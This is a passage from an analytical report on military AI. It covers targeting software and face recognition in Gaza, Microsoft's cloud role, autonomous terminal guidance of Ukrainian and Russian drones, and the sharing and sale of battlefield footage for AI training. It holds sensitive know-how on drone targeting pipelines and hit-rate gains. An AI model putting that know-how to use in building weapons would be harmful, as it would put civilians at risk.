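Both sides agree that the army uses software to combine intelligence and suggest targets, that it keeps some kind of database of militants, and that a person approves each strike. They also agree that the army regards membership of Hamas's military wing as enough to make someone a lawful target. They disagree about the scores, the number of names, how thorough the checks were, and whether officers worked to a fixed allowance of civilian deaths. Records showing how long analysts spent on each target would settle much of this, but the army has not published any. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a Royal United Services Institute commentary, holds that outsiders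 cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but still concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Faces at the checkpoints

In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had initially used face recognition in Gaza to look for hostages. After the ground invasion, the army also used it on Palestinians to search for anyone with ties to armed groups. It used software from the Israeli company Corsight and the face recognition in Google Photos, a free consumer service.

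Google Photos groups pictures that seem to show the same face. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, the army uploaded a database of known people and used the photo search to identify others. An Israeli official said Google Photos worked better than the alternatives. Firstpost reported that the authorities also kept using Corsight's software because they could adapt it, although critics said it produced false matches. On its website, Corsight promised accurate recognition with less than half of a face visible.

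A Google spokesperson told The Intercept that its photo service "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs" (*Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*, 2024). This is true but irrelevant, because the army supplied the identities. Once an account holds labelled faces, the service only has to match new pictures to them. Google's terms forbid uses that cause "serious and immediate harm". The company declined to say whether identifying people for a wanted list broke those terms.

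On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced Palestinians to show their identity papers and undergo what looked like a face scan. The best-known victim of a mistake is the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers stopped at a checkpoint as he tried to leave with his family. They handcuffed, blindfolded, beat and interrogated him over two days, then released him without charge and told him his arrest had been a "mistake". Published accounts do not establish whether the software matched him to the wrong man or correctly recognised him from a list he should not have been on. A stricter matching threshold would reduce the first kind of error but not the second. Nobody has published a count of wrongful arrests.

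In both Ukraine and Gaza, a humane purpose helped to introduce face recognition, and wider use followed. Ukrainian officials publicised its use to identify the dead, while police also used it to search faces at checkpoints. But in Gaza, an enemy army was scanning civilians who had no real choice about passing its checkpoints.

Andersin argues that the scans may have broken the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing civilians to obtain information from them. Soldiers reportedly fired guns to keep people moving through the checkpoints, which would certainly be coercion. The argument is weaker on whether a face counts as "information", since the drafters in 1949 were thinking of interrogation. Andersin also objects, more simply, that a face match identifies a man but doesn't show whether he is a fighter, a civilian or a wounded soldier whom the law protects.

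### Microsoft's cloud

Much of the computing behind this intelligence work ran on commercial services. An Associated Press investigation in February 2025, described in a later AP report carried by The New Arab, found that the army's use of Microsoft products rose steeply after 7 October. The army used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results against its own targeting systems. Some of the AI came from OpenAI, whose language models Microsoft sells through Azure. A translation error could therefore enter the intelligence on a person well before any analyst saw that person's name.

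Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. On 6 August The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

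On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off a unit of the defence ministry from certain cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith explained that Microsoft does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He made no finding about air strikes, and the company kept its other business with the ministry.

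The investigators worked from invoices, emails and other company records. They did not look at the stored data, because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources knew things Microsoft could not find out. Cloud suppliers will often be unable to detect a use that their terms forbid until a whistleblower reports it.

The surveillance may have continued after Microsoft withdrew the services. Intelligence sources told The Guardian, in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft not to contribute to further abuses.

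The inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and promised stricter checks before national security contracts, clearer guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) adds that the company will change how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances. The Decoder noted that the summary did not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. A month earlier EFF, an American digital rights group, had cited reports that Microsoft had fired its country manager for Israel, and complained that the public still did not know exactly which services Microsoft had suspended. Even so, a contested use of AI in war led to tighter company rules in this case, the opposite of what we would expect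 if permitting such uses led to looser rules.

### Findings by the UN and the courts

In November 2024 a UN committee that examines Israeli practices in the occupied territories criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. The committee relied largely on the same press reports, so its criticism does not corroborate them. The International Criminal Court's arrest warrants that month for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant centred on depriving civilians of food, water and medicine. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. Genocide is legally defined by acts and intent, so the finding does not depend on how Lavender worked.

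### How much was due to the software

Very little of the technology was new in October 2023. The Israeli army had already used software to produce targets and rank suspected militants in 2021. In 2023 it changed which people it attacked in their homes and how many others it was prepared to kill.

Israel was bombing family homes before its army created its AI targets division in 2019. In 2002 it bombed the house of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. Because of the outcry, the air force used a smaller bomb the following year on a meeting of Hamas leaders, who escaped. By 2014 strikes on family homes had become common enough for a UN report to call them "a new pattern".

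The Israeli army loosened its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the 7 October attack. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued that day let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on ordinary fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed, but said it still followed the law. Officers interviewed by +972 remembered limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which fell to five after the first week and later rose again. An American general who had helped direct the air war against Islamic State said that the limit for low-level commanders in that campaign was typically zero, and that risking 15 civilians took special permission from the head of US Central Command.

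The permission to adopt Lavender's list wholesale came about two weeks later, so it cannot have caused the first loosening. The pace of bombing points the same way:

| Period | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 war | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 war | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 war | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 war | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
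| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The army struck more targets a day in the first five days than in the following 30, when it averaged about 410. Half of the early targets were what it calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which can be chosen without scoring any individual. The army also authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal on 17 October, according to a +972 source. Nofal was a Hamas brigade commander, senior enough that the army did not need Lavender to find him.

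Lavender's mistakes also probably caused fewer civilian deaths than the army's rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill. Suppose the army bombs 100 marked men at home, ten of them civilians marked in error, and each strike kills five other civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians. A flawless list would have spared the ten men and the 50 people who died with them. The other 450 would still have died, because the army accepted five civilian deaths for each junior militant. Five was the lowest limit B. remembered, and nobody knows the real average per strike, but a higher figure would not change the proportions much.

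Software matters much more to the number of strikes. In 2014 and 2021, +972's sources said, the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets within a few weeks, but in 2023 it did not. Once the army had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, its officers could not identify them all by hand, because the army had never routinely tracked the junior ranks and did not know who they were. Lavender supplied the names, and "Where's Daddy?" indicated when to strike. Without these systems, an equally permissive rule would have produced fewer strikes on homes, and the generals might never have made such a rule without a means of using it. Two years before the war, Unit 8200's commander had complained of a "human bottleneck" in approving targets.

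*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) describes AI as an active participant in the killing. It also warns that governments can blame an algorithm for what their officials decided, so it seems wise not to overstate the software's role. Officers chose the cut-off, and their superiors set the limits on civilian deaths and shouted at them for more targets.

The officers do not agree on how long this lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If so, it ended at about the time the army gave Lavender its general approval, and Lavender's role in the killing was much smaller than the headlines implied. Another said the whole list went into the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, when ground troops had entered Gaza. The sources told +972 that by April 2024 the army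 had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then most of the homes were damaged or destroyed, and the people who had lived in them were in tents and shelters, so the software could no longer link a man to an address.

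## Drones that finish an attack without a pilot, 2022 to 2026

In Gaza, software suggested targets and people ordered the strikes, but on many small attack drones in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target and software then flies the drone into it. This method, called terminal guidance, spread mainly because of radio jamming.

### Why software took over the last stretch

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. Jammers drown out these signals, and soldiers put them beside the tanks and guns they want to protect, so a drone often loses contact just before it arrives. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

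The radio link is also slow. Ukrainian drone crews face delays of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Bondar interviewed dozens of officers, officials and manufacturers. A lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in two seconds, so the pilot is aiming at a place the lorry has already left.

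An onboard computer avoids both problems because it sits next to the camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law. A pilot picked out an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The software controls this model for the last 500 metres.

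### Four functions that people call autonomy

Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon when Bondar did her research, and Ukrainians often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". Much of the confusion about killer robots comes from using that word for four functions that leave different decisions to people.

| Function | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
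| Navigation without satellites | Works out where the drone is by comparing the camera's view with stored maps and images | The destination and the target |
| Detection | Marks objects that look like tanks, lorries or soldiers | Whether to attack any of them |
| Lock-on and pursuit | Follows one object and steers the drone into it | Which object to attack |
| Selection | Picks an object and attacks it | The area, the time and the kinds of target |

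Under the ICRC's definition, a drone is an autonomous weapon system only if it selects its own targets. A drone can perform one function independently and rely entirely on a person for another. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that a person mostly flew the final approach by hand. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a pilot flies the route and the drone flies the final approach itself.

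Detection alone does not attack anything. The defence ministry's Avengers software, which by the ministry's count recognises about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in drone video, is an example mentioned in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*

Lock-on raises a harder question, because the pilot cannot correct the drone or break off the attack once jamming cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a soldier to drop his rifle and raise his hands. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell either, though, and a shell may be in the air for longer. A drone pilot has at least seen the target moments before the strike.

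Lock-on is technically close to target selection. If a drone can already detect and pursue a lorry, the main thing left to remove is the pilot's confirmation.

### What each side claimed, and who confirmed it

Russia's Lancet is a winged drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. In 2023 its manufacturer claimed to have added AI to a newer version, the Lancet-3, and Russian media repeated the claim. In *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner finds nothing to support the claim beyond promotional videos and reports that operators still flew Russian drones by hand that year.

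In October 2023, a month after Kyiv approved the Saker Scout drone, its Ukrainian maker told New Scientist that the drone could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment and had already attacked some without an operator, on a small scale. If true, the drone was selecting its own targets, not only finishing attacks on targets a pilot had chosen. But the company had a new product to sell, and no outside observer seems to have confirmed the claim.

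A second developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who builds drones in Ukraine, has made a similar claim. In June 2026, *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relayed a New Scientist report in which he described a trial about two years earlier. After launch, the drones found and struck targets by themselves, and may have killed people. If they did, this may have been the first time in the war that a machine chose whom to kill, and the public learned of it only about two years later.

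In her interviews, however, Bondar found no drones in Ukraine that routinely carried out the whole sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. She told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that killer robots were not yet on the battlefield. Both accounts could be true, since a single trial that its developer kept quiet about would be easy to miss.

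The evidence for terminal guidance is much better, although the technology spread more slowly than many reports implied. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Frontliner reports that Russian drones with such software came into widespread use the same year. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an independent American research group, dates both sides' growing interest in machine vision to mid-2023. But in June 2025 it judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The institute had less reason to exaggerate than either army, so it looks more likely that 2024 brought the first bulk order than the start of mass use.

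In 2025 machine vision spread to more of the drones that fly deep behind the front. After Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields that June, Ukrainian officials said the drones had switched to AI when they lost their signal. Outsiders cannot check this claim. On 19 June, according to Frontliner, Russia first used in combat a Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link. That October, Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that Frontliner describes as choosing its own targets.

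The V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone in regular service that selects its own targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (mid-2026) is inconsistent about it. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The two statements may be based on different thresholds, since a drone could choose a target without being able to plan its own route or tactics.

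Kryzhanivska (2026), a Ukrainian analyst, reports in her newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. She also reports that Russia had been sending dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, and that analysts suspect it of using the raids to train and calibrate its autonomous systems.

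Dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone by October 2026. Drones of all kinds now carry out most strikes. CSIS puts the share at roughly 80 per cent for both armies, while Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, put it at 95 per cent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure shows how many of those drones had software to finish the attack.

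### What a better hit rate is worth

Bondar's interviewees put the success rate of an ordinary drone attack at around 10 to 20 per cent, and of an attack with software steering the last stretch at around 70 to 80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for one hit is

1 / 0.15 = 6.7 without terminal guidance,

1 / 0.75 = 1.3 with it.

A unit that receives 300 drones a week would go from 45 hits to 225.

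Nobody measured the hit rates that CSIS reports. Several people from military organisations and companies agreed on them, and some of those companies sell the software. The rates roughly fit CSIS's statement that guided drones need one or two attempts per target where crews used to need eight or nine. But CSIS also says that guidance makes a hit three to four times as likely, while the midpoints of its ranges imply five times. A hit means landing within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of the target, so it may disable a tank without destroying it.

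The gain from guidance also depends on how often the pilot hits without it. CSIS reports that skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time unaided, and Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as the baseline for a rise to around 80 per cent. For a pilot who hits four times in ten, guidance cuts the drones needed per hit only from 2.5 to about 1.3.

Even so, the economic case is strong. An FPV drone costs about $500, according to *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025), which draws on interviews with pilots, instructors and officials in Kyiv. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100. At the higher price, the average cost of a hit falls from $3,333 to $800 if manufacturers' claims are accurate. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15 per cent to 18, so an army would be right to buy it even if manufacturers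 greatly exaggerated the improvement.

Breaking Defense (2025), an American trade publication, reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, about a million, and predicted a twelve-fold increase in killing power. The figures don't support so large an increase. If the total stayed at two million and each guided drone was three and a half times as likely to hit, the number of hits would slightly more than double.

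Ukraine probably has stronger reasons than money to automate its drone attacks. Its army has far fewer soldiers than Russia's, and a single FPV strike can take a crew of three to six people, whom Russian forces are trying to find. Crews are less exposed if they need fewer launches per hit. Soldiers can also learn to use the automatic modes in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. Matlack and colleagues report that the cycle of problem, solution and countermeasure often takes weeks, which leaves little time to wait for proof that a new system works.

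*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats the drone war as a coordination failure in which each side gains by escalating, no matter what the other does, and both end up worse off. These numbers fit the claim that each side gains by escalating, but it is doubtful that Ukraine ends up worse off. It may well prefer a war in which both sides have guided drones to one in which neither does, because drones make up for the soldiers it lacks. If so, an agreement on mutual restraint would offer it very little. Kempkey and colleagues expect war to push armies towards less controllable AI where safety reduces speed, but they call this highly conditional, since commanders also want weapons that behave predictably. Commanders have less reason to insist on predictability when a drone is cheap and would otherwise be lost to a jammer.

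### What the training pictures leave out

Detection software learns from labelled pictures. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, learned from publicly available images to recognise categories including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. The label "infantry" describes how people look, but under the law of war, whether they may be attacked also depends on what they are doing. A classifier still labels a surrendering or wounded soldier as infantry, although attacking him is a crime. Soldiers do surrender to drones. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldier until he gave himself up.

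More training images would help drones recognize raised hands, which are visible. They would help less with wounds, because a man lying still may be bleeding, hiding or taking aim. They would not help when identical images require opposite decisions. The same minivan may carry ammunition in the morning and a family in the afternoon, and a farmer in an old army jacket may look like a soldier.

Civilians' safety also depends heavily on where a drone searches, so a drone that could be tolerable over a minefield could be criminal to use over a market. Suppose software correctly labels 95 per cent of soldiers and wrongly labels 5 per cent of civilians as soldiers. These rates are invented, and generous for the front. Among 98 soldiers and two civilians in a trench line, the software would mark about 93 soldiers and almost certainly no civilians. Among two soldiers and 98 civilians in a town, it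 would mark about two soldiers and five civilians, so roughly seven in ten of those marked would be civilians.

Human pilots carried out the worst documented drone attacks on Ukrainian civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone units had killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson since July 2024, and found that the killings amounted to a crime against humanity. Pilots across the Dnipro river used live video to follow people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and then attacked them. They also hit ambulances. Some of the drones may have had software that steadied the final approach, but the commission described deliberate human choices, so it would be a mistake to attribute these deaths to AI.

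The Kherson attacks also weaken an assumption behind much of the debate about autonomous weapons, that having a person choose the targets protects civilians. It protects them only if that person intends to obey the law or fears punishment for breaking it. Still, it is easier to find someone to prosecute when a pilot chooses each victim than it would be if a machine did.

### Who makes the final decision

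Ukraine's position is that a person decides whether to attack. The commanders and officials Bondar interviewed wanted to leave that decision to people and automate as much of the rest as possible, from gathering intelligence to flying the drone. But in early 2025 this was an understanding among commanders, not a written strategy, and no statute defined what it ruled out. Officials also differed about the future. In January 2023 Fedorov told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In September 2026 Zelensky warned the UN General Assembly that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

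Most accounts from the front fit the policy. CSIS describes a typical strike mission in which a commander decides whether to engage, and The Fourth Law's test chief told NPR that humans select the target. Reports that seem to contradict these accounts are often ambiguous. Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war* says that AI makes the final targeting decision on some new drones. Its example, the Hornet, classifies and engages vehicles by itself in the last phase of flight, but it is unclear whether a pilot has already picked the vehicle by then.

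In October 2026, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service published Мартищенко's *Знайшов*, whose headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". One person quoted in the article says, "You may not even see the target", explaining that the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a small square on it. This seems to describe detection, with a pilot still free to ignore the square.

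But it is hard to say what such a pilot decides. According to Bondar, the range at which drones could recognise targets in combat had risen from 300 metres to about a kilometre, while many pilots still worked with cheap, blurry analogue video. A pilot who locks on to a square that the software has drawn around something too small to make out is approving the software's judgement, much as Israeli officers approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds. A policy that a person must decide can keep the same wording even when that person does little more than press a button.

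Accepted practice changed one function at a time. In 2022 a pilot flew the drone all the way to the target, and if the signal was lost, the drone missed. By early 2025 Ukrainian drone schools were adding lock-on to their core courses, and the authorities were giving guidance modules their own supply codes so that the army could buy them in bulk. Terminal guidance was by then close to an ordinary skill and purchase. This is good evidence of normalisation, and it closely matches Bode and Huelss's account of how a procedure that works becomes an accepted standard. As with Ukraine's other AI drones, no ban had existed before the war.

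The argument for lock-on also applies to target selection. If jamming reaches far enough to cut the link before the pilot has found a target, only a drone that chooses its own target can complete the attack. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned to automate guidance over the last stretch first, then bomb release, then targeting, until the pilot need only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. A competitor, the maker of ZIR, was also working towards drones that find and attack targets within a set zone. Each step looks small, so there is no obvious point at which an army would stop to ask for permission.

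Both armies can counter jamming without leaving target selection to the drone, at least at short distances. They widely use drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jammers cannot disrupt and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and movement.

By late 2026, drones that select their own targets had not become ordinary in Ukraine. Developers described trials and road maps, officials still insisted that a human make the decision to attack, and in September the government-linked outlet UNITED24 Media published *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* Russia's position is less clear because it had published no comparable promise and was apparently already using the V2U drone. If Ukrainian crews come to believe that Russian drones choose their own targets and hit more often as a result, they will face pressure to drop the last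 human confirmation, much like the pressure that led them to adopt lock-on.

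## Battlefield data as something to share and sell, 2024 to 2026

A drone can lock on to a tank because its software has learned from many pictures of tanks, and the most useful ones come from other drones' cameras. In 2026 Ukraine's government began letting allied states and foreign companies train AI on its army's recordings. By that summer at least one American company was also selling drone footage from the war, without disclosing where it came from.

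### From a camera to a trained model

When a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a Russian tank, its crew can stream the video into Delta, the army's battlefield map and command system, where officers elsewhere can watch it. The defence minister authorised Delta for all levels of the armed forces on 6 August 2025, according to Шподарева. Soldiers had already been using it for years.

Detection software called Avengers searches the video as it arrives. It processes more than 100,000 drone feeds a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry does not say how many of the things Avengers marks are really tractors, wrecks or decoys, which an officer also needs to know before trusting a mark on the screen. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train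 AI* gives an earlier ministry figure of 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment spotted by AI tools each week. That is more than 600,000 a year, so the figure almost certainly includes many vehicles counted more than once.

Engineers can also use the same video to train software to find other tanks. An annotator takes a few frames from it, draws a box around the tank in each, and picks a label from a list that includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems and infantry. A neural network then predicts what is in the frames and where. A program measures how far each prediction is from the annotator's answer and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, engineers test the network on labelled frames it was not trained on.

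A network that passes has to fit on a small, cheap chip because, as an interviewee told GZERO Media, nobody puts expensive electronics on a drone that flies once. After the network is in use, Russian crews change their nets and camouflage, new videos show the changes, and the work starts again.

The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on this data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean alerting a pilot or attacking without one. Only a system that attacks without a pilot would be an autonomous weapon system, and Ukrainian officials have insisted that a person decides on attacks.

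### Hours of video and labelled frames

The Japan Times (2024) reported that by December 2024 a non-profit Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video from more than 15,000 crews. It took in about six terabytes a day. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, called the footage "food for the AI", according to DroneXL (2024).

Most of that food is raw. The Avengers dataset, most of which comes from Delta, holds five million labelled frames. At 25 frames a second, five million frames would make only

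5,000,000 / 25 = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours of video.

The comparison understates the dataset's worth, because annotators choose frames that differ from each other. But it does show how much of the labour goes into labelling. If labelling a frame took half a minute, five million frames would occupy about 20 people for a year. Few start-ups could afford that, or would have the footage. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers trained small models on small datasets taken from their own operations, social media or selections the ministry had filtered.

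### The opening, from January to September 2026

On 20 January 2026 Brave1, the state's defence technology platform, and Palantir launched the Dataroom, a closed environment in which Ukrainian companies could train AI on the army's recordings of Russian aerial threats. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reports that the first aim was to help interceptor drones find Shahed attack drones. This was an easy first use because a mistake was unlikely to kill a civilian in the air. A Shahed has nobody on board, and airliners have not flown over Ukraine since the invasion. Foreign companies could not take part because the data was too sensitive.

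Less than two months later, on 12 March, the government changed its position. The cabinet adopted Resolution 310, which set up an "experimental project" for military AI and allowed the defence ministries of friendly states to take part. Fedorov, then defence minister, called it a "win-win partnership" in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. Allies would get data from a modern war, and Ukraine would get better autonomous systems sooner. Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) that foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data because it shows how people and machines behave in battle.

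Next, in April, Ukraine announced that German partners would receive data from Delta and other military systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In August the ministry opened Avengers Labs, a platform for training models on the five million frames, to Ukrainian companies. On 24 August Volodymyr Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the platform's first foreign partner.

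In return, Britain promised to support Ukraine with its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The promise is vague, although the press release calls what Britain receives a "goldmine of battlefield data". Three British start-ups already had pilot projects, including one on a sensor system for guarding military bases and one on low-power chips for drones and robots. Three days later a defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". On 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, above all for equipment that keeps working without communications or satellite navigation, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform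 for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

The sharing was more gradual than the announcements of "firsts" suggest. Ukraine had already shared combat data with allies, and a British agreement of June 2025 had provided for feeding front-line data sets into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Britain was the first to get access to the systems for training on the data.

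The rest of the government seems to expect the arrangement to last. A plan from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation calls for a "Defence AI Factory" and a coordination centre for defence data by December 2026, although Resolution 310 still describes its project as an experiment. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in the summer, and in September Fedorov named Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, as the first major investor in his new defence company. Nothing suggests that this influenced the Dataroom contract, but the connection is a reason to publish the contract's terms.

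### What a closed platform prevents

Companies using Ukraine's platform submit their training and testing programs instead of receiving the data files, and the training takes place on the ministry's side. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself". Outside firms audit the platform's security every year. The ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to Livingstone.

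The legal terms are consistent with this. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of Resolution 310 by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, says the resolution forbids direct access that would allow copying or transfer. Each agreement must set the territory and period of use, rules on confidentiality and subcontractors, and penalties for a breach. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Applicants must have no Russian owners and must not be under sanctions. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that gives allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. This is hard to reconcile with the resolution, and the figure appears to be OCHI's total from 2024.

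In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) call battlefield data an "artificial club good" because one member's use leaves just as much for the others, and the owner can still exclude outsiders. They want defence ministries to run the club, because companies that collect the data can make an army dependent on them and keep the lessons from everyone else. Of the Western governments whose policies they reviewed, only Germany, Britain and the United States had published any means of controlling such data. Ukraine, which had far more of it, now has a fuller set of rules than most of those governments. So far as this part of the war changed the rules, it added a written rule with restrictions to a field that had hardly any.

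The restrictions keep the footage in place, but the company still leaves with a trained model. As Herranz points out in *Battlefield Data for AI*, the raw file can stay in Kyiv while what the model learned from it can be used anywhere. Herranz runs a company that sells training data, and so has an interest in stricter standards for competitors, but the technical point is right. A buyer can retrain the model for another purpose, merge it with others, or use it to label new pictures and train a second model on those. By then the product's documentation may not mention Ukraine.

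The model is also a security risk. Anyone who obtains a copy can test it on pictures of tanks under different nets and learn which nets hide them, information Russia would want. Ukraine treats models developed in the project as military goods, so sending one abroad requires an export permit. It is less clear whether this covers a second model trained using the first. None of the contract terms that Asters lists requires a company to delete its model when the licence ends.

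### The private trade

Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels data for the American government, announced in June 2026 that it was adding "half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage" to its library. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the collection was already available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Kant listed intelligence, attack, defence and supply as military uses, and parcel delivery and remote sensing as commercial ones. The agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon gave the company a labelling contract in 2025 worth up to $708 million over seven years.

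Kant did not disclose where the footage came from. The collection is a quarter the size of everything OCHI held at the end of 2024, so the company is unlikely to have pieced it together from social media clips. But no public evidence connects it to OCHI, Brave1 or any Ukrainian ministry. Palantir has a separate partnership with Enabled Intelligence, through which American agencies can send data for labelling, but Herranz cautions that this does not show Palantir supplied or owns the Ukrainian footage.

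The company describes the collection as labelled and validated, but people cannot have drawn boxes on more than a small fraction of it. At 25 frames a second, half a million hours is 45 billion frames, 9,000 times as many as Avengers has. Either software did most of the labelling, or a single label covers a long stretch of video. Both methods are legitimate, but a buyer would be wrong to take "labelled" to mean that a person checked each object.

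MIT Technology Review's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace*, published in September 2026, predicts that drone data will far outlast the wars that produced it. The "Wild West" in its title describes the sellers' secrecy better than it describes the law. Several bodies of law apply to the trade, but none covers a recording all the way from the front through labelling, training and resale to the finished product. An American buyer can learn the footage's format and ask its price, but the public cannot learn who collected it or who allowed its sale.

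Payment terms can also reward violence, because if a broker pays by the hour, or pays more for unusual combat, more violence means more to sell. Herranz says there is no evidence that any data company wants the war to go on, and suggests removing the incentive by tying payment to later revenue and to Ukraine's reconstruction.

### Who is in the frames

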